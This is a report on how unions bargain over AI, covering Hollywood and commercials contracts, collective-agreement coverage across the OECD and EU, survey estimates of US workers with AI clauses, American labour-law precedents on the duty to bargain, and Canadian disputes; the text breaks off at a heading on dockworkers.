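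During the strike, Epic Games gave its online game Fortnite a Darth Vader character that used AI to talk with players. The AI copied the voice of James Earl Jones, who had agreed to AI use of his voice before he died in 2024. SAG-AFTRA accepted that performers and their estates may license replicas. But other actors had previously imitated Vader in games, and SAG-AFTRA objected that Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions had replaced their work without telling the union.

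SAG-AFTRA filed its *Charge Against Employer* (2025) with the National Labor Relations Board in May, accusing Llama of refusing to bargain in good faith. The law firm Proskauer wrote in *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) that the case could set a major precedent, but the union apparently withdrew the charge by the end of July. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reported the withdrawal based on social media posts that neither side had confirmed.

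Epic has since extended the technology to let people who build their own Fortnite worlds add AI characters that talk with players, according to Carcasole's April 2026 update to *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

Consent clauses protect the person whom the AI copies, but the actor who loses the job may be someone else. In this case, Jones's estate could give Epic its consent, but the impressionists had no say because the AI didn't copy them, and most workers outside entertainment are in the same position as the impressionists.

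### Commercials

In April 2025 SAG-AFTRA reached a deal without a strike with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and advertising agencies. Members approved it with 96.90% in favour (Von Till, Fritch and Crabtree-Ireland, 2025). The deal bars using performances under the contract to train generative AI without consent. Neither Hollywood union has won this protection from the film studios.

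It also makes replicas relatively expensive. An advertiser that uses a replica for work the actor would have done in person owes 1.5 session fees for each commercial, according to *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025) by DLA Piper, the law firm that led the talks for the advertisers. The firm adds that advertisers can count one of those fees towards the payments for showing the commercial, which the actor receives as if she had appeared in person.

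The rule for synthetic performers resembles the "Tilly Tax" that the film studios later resisted. When a synthetic performer appears in a commercial with at least one human principal on camera, the advertiser again owes 1.5 session fees, plus pension and health contributions. If every performer is synthetic, the advertiser only has to negotiate in good faith over what contribution, "if any", it will make. SAG-AFTRA says the deal removes the economic advantage of synthetic performers, but this gap could make it cheaper to use no human performers at all. An advertiser owes the fee for a car commercial with a human driver and a synthetic passenger, but may avoid it by making the driver synthetic too.

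Two strikes in two years had presumably made the threat of a third believable. The advertisers also got something in return, because the deal held cable and some network rates at their 2022 level and lengthened the maximum period for using a commercial from 21 months to 24.

Most actors in commercials are not famous, so fame cannot fully explain who wins limits on AI. But the same union negotiated the film, game and commercials contracts, using its earlier agreements as precedents. In the game talks, it took its definition of generative AI from its animation contract and defended several demands as standard in its other agreements. The spread of these terms is therefore weak evidence that a different union, with different employers, could win them.

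### What other workers lack

Call centres have almost none of Hollywood's advantages. Customers don't ask for an agent by name, and a company can often send calls to another site. AI may also make strikers easier to replace. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and lower-skilled workers. If AI helps new recruits perform more like experienced agents, a strike by experienced agents would disrupt the business less.

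Software developers are in a stronger position in some respects. A company cannot quickly replace the people who understand its code, and it may want copyright in what they write. But most developers have no union, let alone joint bargaining with employers. Retail workers have some leverage because shops need staff on site and a picket line outside a supermarket is highly visible, but shoppers can go to a nearby competitor.

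Office workers' situation may differ most from Hollywood's. Their employers range from insurers to universities, and no association could bargain for all of them. An insurer also does not need copyright in the letters it sends about claims. Work Shift, a news site about jobs and training, notes that unions represent few American workers, especially in offices.

Individual skill does not make up for the lack of a union. The article that describes the call-centre study also cites research on freelancers whose work competed with AI text and image tools. Their employment and earnings fell after those tools appeared, and a strong record did not protect them.

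### A model or an exception?

Molly Kinder, who wrote the Brookings case study, argues that the writers' victory matters for all workers. Danny Tolli, a television writer she interviewed, compared the strikers to a canary in a coal mine, warning other workers that their jobs could be next. If Hollywood is a model for other industries, organisation matters more than fame. We would then expect strong AI clauses wherever unions are strong, even if their members aren't famous, and we would expect more people in jobs exposed to AI to form unions to get those clauses.

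Kinder also makes the best-known case for caution. In Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers, generative AI, and the future of work*, she calls the writers' contract a blueprint but notes that unions represent only about 6% of private-sector workers, and a smaller share in some fields. An essay in TIME describes this as a "Great Mismatch," in which the occupations AI is most likely to disrupt are the least likely to have unions. If Hollywood is an exception, strong limits would probably stay concentrated among workers who are hard to replace or have a legal right they can license. Unions elsewhere would get notice and consultation, and most office workers would get neither.

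The two readings are partly compatible, since a blueprint can be sound even if few people can use it. They differ on unionised workers who lack a valuable face or voice. The game performers' strike gives some support to the exception reading, because these less recognisable actors won narrower terms despite a long strike. The commercials deal supports the blueprint reading, but much better evidence for it would be a union of call-centre agents or warehouse staff winning a job guarantee or a ban on an AI tool.

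## How many workers do collective agreements cover, and how many agreements mention AI?

Collective agreements cover about a third of employees in the OECD's 38 member countries, and only a minority of those agreements seem to mention AI. Governments have tracked coverage for decades, but only a few surveys and inventories track AI clauses, so nobody knows exactly how many workers are covered by one. In the United States, the best available survey suggests that fewer than one in ten workers are.

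### Forty years of decline

Between 1985 and 2023/24, average bargaining coverage in the OECD fell from 47% to about 34%, and union density halved from 30% to 15%. The OECD has no 1985 coverage figures for 14 of its current members, including Poland and Mexico, so the size of the fall in coverage is approximate. Union density rose in several countries during the pandemic, mainly because non-members were more likely to lose their jobs.

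Coverage in individual countries varies widely around these averages. In *More bark than bite*, Müller and Schulten (2026) put it at 100% in Italy and Belgium, 98% in Austria and France, and 12% in Poland. The United States is near the bottom of that range. Unions represented 11.1% of American employees in 2024, and 9.9% were members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The OECD average weights countries by their number of employees, so the large American workforce pulls it down.

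Union membership and agreement coverage are close in the United States because a union contract there normally covers only workplaces that have a union. Even in Estonia, where 5.6% of employees are union members, agreements cover 19%.

### Who counts as covered

The OECD counts employees whose terms come from a valid agreement signed by a genuine union, at any level from a single company to the whole country. Someone with both a sectoral and a company agreement counts once. Agreements that only set a national minimum wage do not count.

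The coverage rate also depends on whether the total includes employees who have no right to bargain, such as police officers, soldiers or certain civil servants in some countries. If a country has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom have no right to bargain, and agreements cover 450, the unadjusted rate is 45%. The adjusted rate, which leaves out the 100, is 50%. The OECD's international comparisons use adjusted rates.

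Sources can still give different figures for the same country. The table compares Müller and Schulten's figures, most of which come from the OECD's database, with those governments submitted for the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

| Country | Müller and Schulten, 2024 or latest year | Government figure for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
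| Italy | 100% | 100% |
| Austria | 98% | 94.9% |
| France | 98% | None submitted |
| Sweden | 88% | 88% |
| Germany | 49% | 49.5% |
| Romania | 42% | 28% |
| Bulgaria | 26% | 16.2% |
| Poland | 12% | 11.6% |

The sources broadly agree on which countries have high coverage, but their figures for Romania differ by 14 percentage points. Small changes from year to year may reflect a new method. Malta, for example, used a different data source for each year it reported.

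High coverage doesn't necessarily mean strong bargaining. The OECD warns that it can hide fragmented negotiations, weak unions or expired agreements that remain formally valid. Portugal has 83% coverage, but many of its agreements were already old in 2013. An employee whose agreement dates from 2015 counts as covered even if it doesn't mention software. Coverage is therefore an upper limit on how many workers bargained AI clauses can reach.

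### How agreements reach people who never joined a union

Coverage depends on whether employers belong to associations as well as whether workers belong to unions. While union density halved, the share of private-sector employees whose firms belong to an employers' association fell only from 59% in the 1980s to about 55% in 2023/24.

Suppose an industry has 100,000 employees, of whom 10,000 belong to a union and 55,000 work for firms in the employers' association. A sectoral agreement would cover those 55,000. If the government extended it to the other 45,000, a union with 10% of the workforce as members would have negotiated for everyone, including any terms on AI.

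A government can extend a collective agreement only if unions and employers have signed it. Müller and Schulten identify employers' unwillingness to negotiate as a key obstacle, particularly in Central and Eastern Europe. German employers can also avoid sectoral terms by joining associations that let members opt out of their collective agreements.

Collective agreements cover almost all workers in Austria for a different reason. Nearly all companies must belong to the Economic Chamber, which signs agreements on the employers' side, so a software firm in Vienna cannot avoid the sectoral agreement by leaving the chamber.

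The Nordic countries rely more on union membership. In Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, unions or bodies linked to them run state-subsidized unemployment insurance, an arrangement known as the Ghent system. This gives workers a reason to join even if they care little about bargaining. More than 60% of employees in Denmark and Sweden are union members, and agreements cover 82% of employees in Denmark and 88% in Sweden. The system has weakened as private funds have begun to offer unemployment insurance without requiring union membership.

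All nine EU countries that Müller and Schulten place above 80% coverage bargain mainly by sector and have some state support. Belgium, Finland, France and Spain often use extension. Coverage fell steeply in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which all passed reforms limiting sectoral bargaining. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of extension, because governments that restrict sectoral bargaining often weaken unions in other ways too. But no EU country has reached 80% coverage through company-level bargaining alone.

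### The European Union's 80% threshold

The EU has tried to raise coverage through its 2022 Directive on adequate minimum wages. Member states with coverage below 80% must improve conditions for collective bargaining, publish an action plan to increase coverage gradually, and review the plan at least every five years.

The OECD counts ten EU countries above the threshold, while Müller and Schulten count nine. The difference may come from Slovenia. The OECD's latest figure for it dates from 2016, but Müller and Schulten used a newer national figure of 66%. Like Müller and Schulten, the Commission treats 18 of the 27 member states as below the threshold.

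Denmark, supported by Sweden, asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the directive. It argued that the EU had no power to legislate on pay, which the EU treaties leave to member states. On 11 November 2025 the court upheld most of the directive, reasoning that the EU may regulate how countries set wages as long as it does not interfere directly with wage levels. It struck down two provisions on statutory minimum wages. One listed criteria that governments had to use when setting them, and the other stopped governments from lowering them if they adjust them automatically for inflation.

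The duty to write an action plan still applies. Ratti, a labour law scholar at the University of Luxembourg, describes it as a duty "of means, not results". Poland must plan to increase its coverage, but it does not break EU law if coverage stays at 12%.

By May 2026, 12 of the 18 countries had submitted plans, but Germany, the largest country below the threshold, had not. In a European Trade Union Institute brief, Müller and Schulten found that most plans favoured training, publicity campaigns and better statistics over changes to bargaining law. Ireland promised to work towards giving unions access to workplaces, but only under "agreed criteria", which Müller and Schulten think lets employers veto access. Estonia's plan was shorter than the list of measures dropped from it because employers objected.

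Greece went furthest. Its government, unions and employers agreed on a plan that makes agreements easier to extend and keeps expired ones fully in force until new ones replace them, even for new employees. The plan reverses much of what Greece did during its debt crisis, and parliament began putting it into law in January 2026. It could raise coverage well above the current estimate of 28%, but it may also leave more workers with outdated terms.

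The Commission was milder in its July assessment, finding that all 12 plans formally met the directive's requirements and that it was too early to judge their effects. But it too found that many plans were vaguer about changes to bargaining rules than about publicity. The Commission has less reason than a union institute to favour stronger bargaining, so its agreement makes the criticism more convincing.

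The directive is about wages, so a country could reach 80% coverage without a single AI clause. Higher coverage would mainly extend any such clause that unions win to more workers. Poland's plan might also help more directly, because it would let agreements cover more subjects.

### What American union members report

The most useful American evidence is still Hertel-Fernandez's 2025 survey of 1,634 union members for Equitable Growth. The polling company YouGov carried out the interviews, which asked whether members' contracts required the employer to do any of six things with electronic monitoring or automated tracking tools:

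- notify workers before introducing them
- explain how it will use the data
- limit what data it collects
- give workers access to the data
- let workers correct the data
- let workers dispute decisions based on it

Some 38% of members reported at least one of these protections, usually only one or two. Another 42% did not know, and the remaining fifth or so said that their contract had none. Among members who gave a definite answer, about two-thirds reported a protection, so Equitable Growth overstates the finding when it concludes that most members do not believe they have such protections.

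The two-thirds figure is probably too high for union members as a whole, because people are more likely to know about a clause that exists than to be sure that there isn't one. Members may also misremember their contracts, and Hertel-Fernandez did not check their answers against the texts.

Among members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one protection, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unions were responding to recent advances in AI. Hertel-Fernandez doubts that the gap arose because members had longer to learn about the older contracts, since the pattern differs from one protection to another. Some of the older clauses may concern cameras or vehicle tracking and have little to do with AI.

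Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a protection, as were those that had invited members to bargaining sessions. The strike result is consistent with what happened in Hollywood, where the threat of lost production helped win AI terms. But members who attend bargaining sessions or prepare for a strike probably also know their contract better, which could also explain the correlations.

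Kresge's Berkeley inventory draws on the contracts themselves, so unlike the survey, it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It includes more than 175 agreements, roughly a third of those Kresge reviewed. That share is close to the survey's 38%, but this may be a coincidence. Kresge set out to document how unions have dealt with digital technology in general, including through long-standing provisions, not to estimate how common AI clauses are. Counting agreements also gives a contract for 50 librarians the same weight as one for 50,000 nurses.

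### What European unions report

The most frequently quoted figure for Europe is that 20% of service-sector unions have an agreement that addresses AI. It comes from Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, in *Collective bargaining practices on AI and algorithmic management in European services sectors*. Between May and September 2023, they surveyed officials from unions affiliated with UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, and received 148 responses from 32 countries.

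Only 90 respondents answered the question about agreements. Of these, 20% (about 18 people) said they had such an agreement, 69% said they did not, and 11% did not know. Respondents were individual officials, so two from the same union could have reported the same agreement. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) pairs the 20% with the full 148 responses, which makes the figure look more reliable than it is.

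In answer to a separate question, 42% of the same 90 respondents said their union was bargaining on AI-related subjects. Some of these respondents may already have had an agreement, but at least half of them had not reported one, so the share with an agreement has probably risen since 2023. The reported agreements were most likely to mention data protection and rarely mentioned hiring, such as automated CV screening. The largest unmet demand was for a right to overturn automated decisions. 68% of respondents wanted to bargain over this, but only 13% were doing so.

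Brunnerová and colleagues also analysed 31 agreements and found that most referred to technology only in general terms. Their definition of AI was broad enough to include many ordinary tools for managing staff remotely, so a union might count a rule about reading employees' emails as an AI clause.

A second wave followed in 2025. *Regulierung als Innovationsmotor* (Kahancová, Medas and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear increase in the share of unions bargaining over AI. But only 47 of the 195 responses across the two waves came from the second. Unions already interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so some of the increase could come from a change in who took part.

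Kahancová and colleagues collected 108 more agreements, many of them from Spain, where national unions and employers had encouraged AI clauses. The most common subjects were training, employee involvement, data protection and working time. The researchers caution that differences from the first collection mainly reflect which agreements they found rather than a change in what unions want.

Other counts vary so widely that they must be measuring different things. Euronews (2025) reported in October that UNI Europa knew of 23 European agreements that mentioned algorithmic management. A study cited in Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) found 242 company agreements mentioning AI in France alone. In official Spanish statistics for 2023, 110 of 1,773 agreements (about 6%) regulated new technology. The Spanish figure is unusual in having a clear denominator,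 but it covers new technology in general, not just AI. Researchers who search for examples can show what terms unions have negotiated, but not what share of workers those terms cover.

### How many American workers have a clause?

For the United States, it is possible to make a rough estimate by combining coverage with the survey of union members:

effective reach = bargaining coverage × share of covered workers with a clause

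Multiplying coverage of 11.1% by a share of 38% gives about 4.2% of American employees, or one in 24. This assumes that no member who answered "don't know" has a protection. The table shows how much the estimate changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the members who did not know | Union members with a protection | American employees with a protection |
|---|---|---|
| None has one | 38% | 4.2% |
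| They have one as often as members who knew | 66% | 7.3% |
| All have one | 80% | 8.9% |

Even the highest figure leaves out nine in ten employees. If every union contract had an AI clause, those clauses would still cover only 11.1% of employees, so raising the figure much further would require more union contracts.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the survey covers all electronic monitoring and automated tracking, including systems with no AI. A duty to notify also counts the same as a strict limit on data collection. If we count only notice, which 23% of members reported, the same calculation gives about 2.6% of employees.

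The estimate may be too low because Hertel-Fernandez did not ask about several other kinds of AI clause, such as a guarantee against layoffs or an actor's right to refuse a digital replica. The calculation also applies union members' answers to everyone a union represents, although roughly one in nine of those workers is not a member. That should matter less, since members and non-members in the same bargaining unit have the same contract.

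Multiplying the European figures in the same way would be a mistake, because the 20% is a share of the union officials who answered a question. Each official may represent anyone from the workers at a small company to a country's entire banking sector.

Monitoring is far more common than protection against it. In a 2024 survey of 1,273 American workers, also by Hertel-Fernandez, 69% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, and 40% received their schedules or tasks at least partly from automated systems. A survey of 18,429 adults in early 2025 found that about 42% of employees had their performance monitored by technology at least a little. The surveys asked different questions, but by either measure most monitored workers have no union clause about monitoring.

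### Clauses and exposure by sector

American unions don't seem to have won the most protections where monitoring is most common. Union members in professional services, finance, information, construction, transport, the Postal Service and protective services were the most likely to report having a protection. Members in education, retail and manufacturing were among the least likely, yet retail and manufacturing workers report above-average monitoring, as do workers in health care and hospitality.

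Equitable Growth compared nine industries and found, if anything, a slightly negative relationship between monitoring and protection, although information and transport rank high on both. Nine industries are too few to establish a pattern, and some samples are very small. Finance had only 23 respondents, so one different answer would have changed its result by more than four percentage points.

Even if many of an industry's union members have AI protections, those protections may reach few of its workers. Most American bank employees have no union, so a bank teller is unlikely to have AI protections even if most unionised finance workers do. Public and private union members reported protections at similar rates, but unions represent a much larger share of public employees, so a government worker is more likely to have them than a private-sector worker.

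In the 2024 survey, unionised workers were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring. Their employers may monitor them more, or union contracts may make them more aware of monitoring.

Besides monitoring workers, AI can disrupt their jobs. The workers whose jobs generative AI is most likely to disrupt tend not to have unions, which is the "Great Mismatch" mentioned earlier. A unionized supermarket cashier might need a better clause about scheduling software, but an insurance clerk without a union would first need a contract.

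In Europe, sectoral agreements bring more office workers into the negotiations. Kahancová and colleagues found the most bargaining over AI in manufacturing, information and communications technology, finance and logistics. Bargaining over AI may vary more by region than by industry. Birte Dedden of UNI Europa told WageIndicator that new clauses had come especially from Spain and Italy, while unions in Central and Eastern Europe often had more urgent problems, including their own survival. Many of those unions work in countries with low coverage, so their members are less likely to have an AI clause, and any clause they win will usually reach fewer people.

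## Which decisions about AI must employers bargain over?

American employers generally have to bargain with a union before they use AI to monitor or discipline its members. They can usually put AI into a new product without bargaining. Neither the Supreme Court nor the National Labor Relations Board has ruled on whether they must bargain before replacing staff with AI, so that question is unsettled. In Canada in 2026, several employers rejected AI clauses or refused to discuss them, often arguing that the technology was changing too fast.

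### Mandatory and permissive subjects

By law, employers must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are called mandatory subjects. Congress rejected a detailed list of subjects in 1947 and left the phrase open, so the Board and the courts decide what it covers. Any other lawful topic is a "permissive" subject. Either side may raise it, and both may agree to put it in an enforceable contract, but neither may insist on it to the point of deadlock. For example, if a union wanted an insurer to stop selling policies priced by AI, the insurer could decline to discuss it, and the union could not hold up the rest of the contract over it.

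Clauses on permissive subjects can also be weaker after they are signed. In a 2026 case, the NLRB found that an employer had not breached its duty to bargain when it changed contract terms on electing the union's on-site committee, because the subject was not mandatory. A union might therefore need arbitration or a lawsuit to enforce an AI clause on a permissive subject.

Even when AI eliminates jobs, the employer may have to bargain only over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay and transfers, and not over the decision itself. In effects bargaining, the union starts by assuming the jobs will be lost. If the union can bargain over the decision, it can propose alternatives while the jobs still exist, and the employer must wait for an agreement or a genuine impasse before going ahead.

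### Fibreboard: replacing workers to save on labour

In 1959, four days before its union contract expired, the paper products company Fibreboard told the union at its plant in Emeryville, California, that a contractor would take over maintenance. Fibreboard expected to save about $225,000 a year because the contractor, Fluor, had promised to use fewer workers and spend less on benefits and overtime. Fibreboard told the union that negotiating a new contract would be pointless, since the company would soon have no employees for the contract to cover.

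The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that Fibreboard should have bargained with the union before contracting out its maintenance work. It reasoned that losing a job to a contractor falls within the plain meaning of "terms and conditions of employment". The company's basic operation had not changed, since Fluor's employees did the same work in the same plant, and Fibreboard had invested no capital. Its motive was to cut labour costs, which unions and employers regularly negotiate. The Court held that the union should have had a chance to answer the complaint about costs, even without proof that talks would have succeeded. It upheld a severe remedy, requiring Fibreboard to restart its maintenance operation and reinstate the workers with back pay.

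The ruling covered only this type of contracting out, but three of the eight justices who took part wanted a clearer limit. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for them that the decision imposed no duty to bargain over investment in "labor-saving machinery", which he placed at "the core of entrepreneurial control". He recognised that automation could be cruel to workers, but thought only Congress could give unions more power over it. His opinion did not bind later courts, but the Supreme Court drew on it in its next major case on the subject.

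### First National Maintenance: dropping a customer

First National Maintenance supplied cleaning and maintenance staff to businesses in New York. One client, a nursing home in Brooklyn, paid it the workers' wages plus a weekly fee. In 1977 the company was losing money on the contract, and it cancelled after asking for a higher fee and not getting one. About 35 workers, who had voted for a union four months earlier, received three days' notice. The union asked for a delay to allow time for bargaining, but the company refused.

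The U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) sorted management decisions into three groups:

- Choices about advertising, product design and finance affect jobs only indirectly, so the employer need not bargain over them.
- Production quotas, work rules and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about the relationship between employer and employee, so the employer must bargain over them.
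- Some decisions eliminate jobs directly but for reasons unrelated to how the employer treats its staff, such as the unprofitable nursing home contract. The employer must bargain over these only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

The Court saw little benefit in bargaining over whether to close part of a business, because a union would mostly try to delay or stop the closure and could offer any concessions during talks about the effects. The employer might need speed and secrecy, and might owe large sums in back pay if it misjudged whether it had to bargain. The Court concluded that First National had to bargain only over the effects, though "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". The company and the union eventually agreed on severance pay.

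Labour costs probably explain much of the difference between the two cases. Fibreboard's workers could have offered to work for less, but First National's workers had less to offer because the nursing home reimbursed First National for their wages and the dispute was over the company's fee.

The Court expressly took no view on automation, which it said should depend on the facts of each case.

### Three uses of AI

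Consider an insurer with 40 unionised claims handlers whose contract does not mention AI.

| What the insurer does | Must it bargain over the decision? | Must it bargain over the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the handlers with AI that does the same work | Disputed | Yes |
| Uses AI to track and score the handlers | Yes | Yes, including any use of the scores in discipline |
| Launches a new AI-based product that needs no handlers | Probably not | Yes |

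#### AI replaces the team

The union would compare the AI system to Fluor, Fibreboard's contractor, and argue that the insurer still handles the same claims and is replacing people to save on wages. The insurer would reply that Fibreboard exchanged one group of workers for another, while the insurer is buying labour-saving technology, which Stewart said an employer could do without bargaining.

How the insurer pays for the AI might affect the outcome. Building its own model and a data centre to run it would be a large capital investment, which supports the insurer's argument. Most insurers would presumably pay a monthly subscription instead, and that looks more like Fibreboard's deal with Fluor, which Fibreboard could end on 60 days' notice.

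The union's case could also be weaker if the AI costs a tenth of what the handlers earn. No pay cut they could accept would match that, and the insurer could argue that bargaining has no realistic chance of saving the jobs. But the union can offer more than pay cuts. It might propose that the insurer retrain the handlers or shrink the team only as people leave, and the handlers may know which claims the software gets wrong. Under the reasoning in *Fibreboard*, the union would not have to show that the insurer was likely to accept its proposals.

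Older cases give the union some support. The Board twice required bargaining before printing businesses replaced union workers with machines, but both rulings came before 1981. A federal appeals court later sided with cinema projectionists whose employer said new technology had made them unnecessary. That employer had waited years after installing the technology to lay them off, which suggested it simply wanted to cut labour costs. An insurer that dismissed its handlers the week its AI went live would have a better argument. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge over the AI Darth Vader that might have led to a ruling on AI, but apparently withdrew it.

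#### AI monitors the team

The law is much clearer on monitoring, which resembles the quotas and work rules that employers have to negotiate. Marvin Kaplan, a former NLRB chairman who now works at a law firm that advises employers, says in Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026) that an employer must bargain over both whether to use monitoring tools and what it does with the information. For example, a delivery company that wants to track how long its trucks stop has to negotiate over the tracking and over whether a long stop can lead to discipline. Kaplan's clients would probably prefer a narrower duty, so his view carries some weight.

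In 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew earlier guidance on electronic monitoring, according to Jackson Lewis. Such guidance explains how the Board's prosecutors read the law, and withdrawing it did not remove the duty to bargain. But the insurer can install the system once talks reach a genuine impasse.

#### AI changes the product

Suppose the insurer starts selling flood cover that pays out automatically when a sensor in the customer's basement detects water. Nobody has to file a claim, so the insurer needs fewer claims handlers. The choice of product belongs to management. Even if the new policy replaces the old one and eliminates jobs, *First National Maintenance* suggests that the insurer would have to bargain only over the effects on workers.

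This gives employers a reason to present a cost cut as a new product. A chatbot that settles claims overnight is cheaper than a night shift and arguably provides a better service. In the 1984 Otis Elevator case, the Board asked whether the company's decision was based on labour costs or on a change in the direction of the business. That question is hard to answer when an employer wants both, and the union rarely sees the internal documents that would show which mattered more.

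### How a contract can leave the employer free to act

A union may already have given up its right to bargain over AI. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists matters that the employer can decide alone. Whether such a clause covers AI depends on how strictly the National Labor Relations Board reads it, and the Board has changed its approach twice since 2019.

Under the current rule, an employer may act alone only if the union clearly and unmistakably gave up its right to bargain over that specific issue. OnLabor (2024) reported that the Board restored this standard in December 2024, in a case about Endurance Environmental Solutions. A general right to "introduce new equipment and methods" would probably not let an employer start scoring its staff with AI. Kaplan says most contracts he has seen have no specific AI terms, and he warns employers not to assume a broad management-rights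 clause is enough.

Endurance replaced a rule from the 2019 MV Transportation case that was easier for employers to meet. Under the old rule, a change only had to fall within the scope of something the contract allowed, so the same words about new equipment might have covered the AI scores.

If the contract does allow the change, a promise not to strike leaves the union with few options. Suppose a contract runs from January 2027 to December 2029, and the employer brings in AI under its management-rights clause in March 2027. An arbitrator would find no breach, and a strike would violate the no-strike clause. The union could probably still bargain over severance and retraining, since Kaplan says the duty to bargain over such effects generally survives, although the courts have complicated it. Otherwise it would have to wait almost three years for the contract to expire. The management-rights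 and no-strike clauses normally lapse then, so the union could strike for a limit on AI, but many of the affected members might already have lost their jobs.

### Where the Board is heading

The Board may soon make it easier for employers to rely on these clauses. Crystal Carey, its general counsel and chief prosecutor, wrote in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she wants the Board to overturn Endurance and return to the 2019 standard. She also plans to challenge two 2023 decisions that limit when employers can cite "past practice" as a reason not to bargain. If the Board overturned them, a company that had updated its scheduling software every year without objection might argue that adding AI was just another update.

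Carey's arguments have no legal effect unless the Board adopts them, the law firm Dinsmore notes in *NLRB’s General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges*. Her memo tells regional offices to keep prosecuting cases under existing precedent. But the Board has had a 3–1 Republican majority since August 2026, which Jackson Lewis expects to last until at least December 2027. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that in September the new majority overturned a precedent for the first time, one on how far employers may punish workers' outbursts during pickets and similar protests. A return to the 2019 standard therefore seems likely.

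That would not settle whether replacing workers with AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, but the answer would matter less because more unions would be found to have signed away the right to bargain over it. Unions now negotiating contracts have good reason to insist that the management-rights clause exclude AI. Legislators could settle the question, and the Center for American Progress' *State and Local Policymakers Can Raise Standards and Build Power for Workers* suggests that states make AI a mandatory subject for public employees.

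### Refusals in British Columbia

Unions in British Columbia say that employers in several industries will not bargain over AI. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) quotes Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the AI committee of the BC Federation of Labour, as saying that employers had been "flat out refusing", including in talks with dockworkers, health-care workers and teachers. The employers said that nobody knows what AI is yet and that it is moving too fast.

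The British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT) explained its position in more detail. Its faculty and staff association, which has 1,800 members, wanted three things:

- to add AI to the contract's existing terms on technological change, along with principles to keep it from harming employees
- to set up a joint committee on the technology
- to make BCIT disclose any AI surveillance and have a person review AI decisions about hiring and discipline

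Chris Hudson, a vice-president at BCIT, said it was impractical to agree on contract language because issues around AI were "just always changing". He added that BCIT already had an AI council made up of different levels of the school's leadership. The union was not persuaded, but AI was not among its priorities, so it dropped the proposals and reached a deal in May.

Hudson's argument has some force against detailed rules. A clause that names particular tools could be out of date within months, and neither side could easily change it before the contract expired. The argument is much weaker against a joint committee, which can discuss whatever has changed since its last meeting. The teachers' union had also asked for a committee, and its representative Lena Palermo said the employer would not even discuss it. The argument is also weaker against requiring a person to review dismissals, because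 that requirement doesn't depend much on which software recommended them.

Film crews in the same province already have an AI clause. Braunwarth also works for Local 891 of IATSE, a union of about 10,000 film and theatre workers. Its contract defines terms such as generative AI, requires employers to consult the union before they deploy an AI tool, and protects employees from liability if, for example, a tool they had to use infringes copyright. Some of the wording comes from contracts that other IATSE locals signed in 2023. Braunwarth, who has an interest in defending the contract because she helps represent the union, says the clause "holds up" but needs a revamp. The example shows that an employer can agree to AI terms while the technology is still changing. It is weaker evidence that limits on AI can spread beyond the industry, since this wording passed from one group of film workers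 to another.

### An Ontario ruling and a Toronto deal

On 17 August 2026, an Ontario arbitration board rejected a proposal by the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) that would only have required hospitals to notify the union whenever they expected to use AI. The board ruled that the existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The dispute covered 14,000 allied health and paramedical employees at 57 hospitals. Ontario sends hospital contract disputes to arbitrators instead of allowing strikes, so the board was setting the terms of a new contract, not interpreting an old one.

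The ruling against OPSEU may still help the union. If a hospital brings in AI without following the article on technological change, OPSEU can quote the board's view that the article applies. But the union may first have to show that the tool counts as a technological change, and if the hospital gives no notice, the union may not know the tool exists. The contract expires on 31 March 2027, so OPSEU can soon ask again.

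The Canadian Union of Public Employees, which has nearly 310,000 members in Ontario, advises its locals not to rely on a single AI clause. One of its suggestions is to use bans on contracting out to stop employers from giving members' work to AI. This treats AI as a kind of contractor, much as an American union would under *Fibreboard*. The Canadian argument would rest on the contract, so the union would have to win the ban and then persuade an arbitrator that software counts as a contractor.

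Staff at the University of Toronto got further with the threat of a strike. More than 6,100 of them were ready to walk out in autumn 2026, mainly because the university planned to save $20 million by not replacing people who left. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) describes how AI became more important as the talks went on. The two sides settled at the last minute on stronger job protections and a letter of intent on AI, one of the first in Canada. The letter recognises the need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer AI training and monitor how AI affects administrative work.

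The letter does not stop the university from using AI agents or chatbots in place of staff, but it addresses some of the same issues as the proposals that BCIT had called impractical a few months earlier. The Toronto union was prepared to strike, mostly over job security, while the BCIT union had decided that AI was not worth delaying a deal.

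## What have American unions outside entertainment won?

American unions outside entertainment have mostly won the right to hear about AI and discuss it with their employers. Several have also won promises that AI will not cause layoffs. Outright bans are rarer, and the broadest cover dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, whose employers may not use AI for clerical work or build fully automated terminals.

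### Dockworkers

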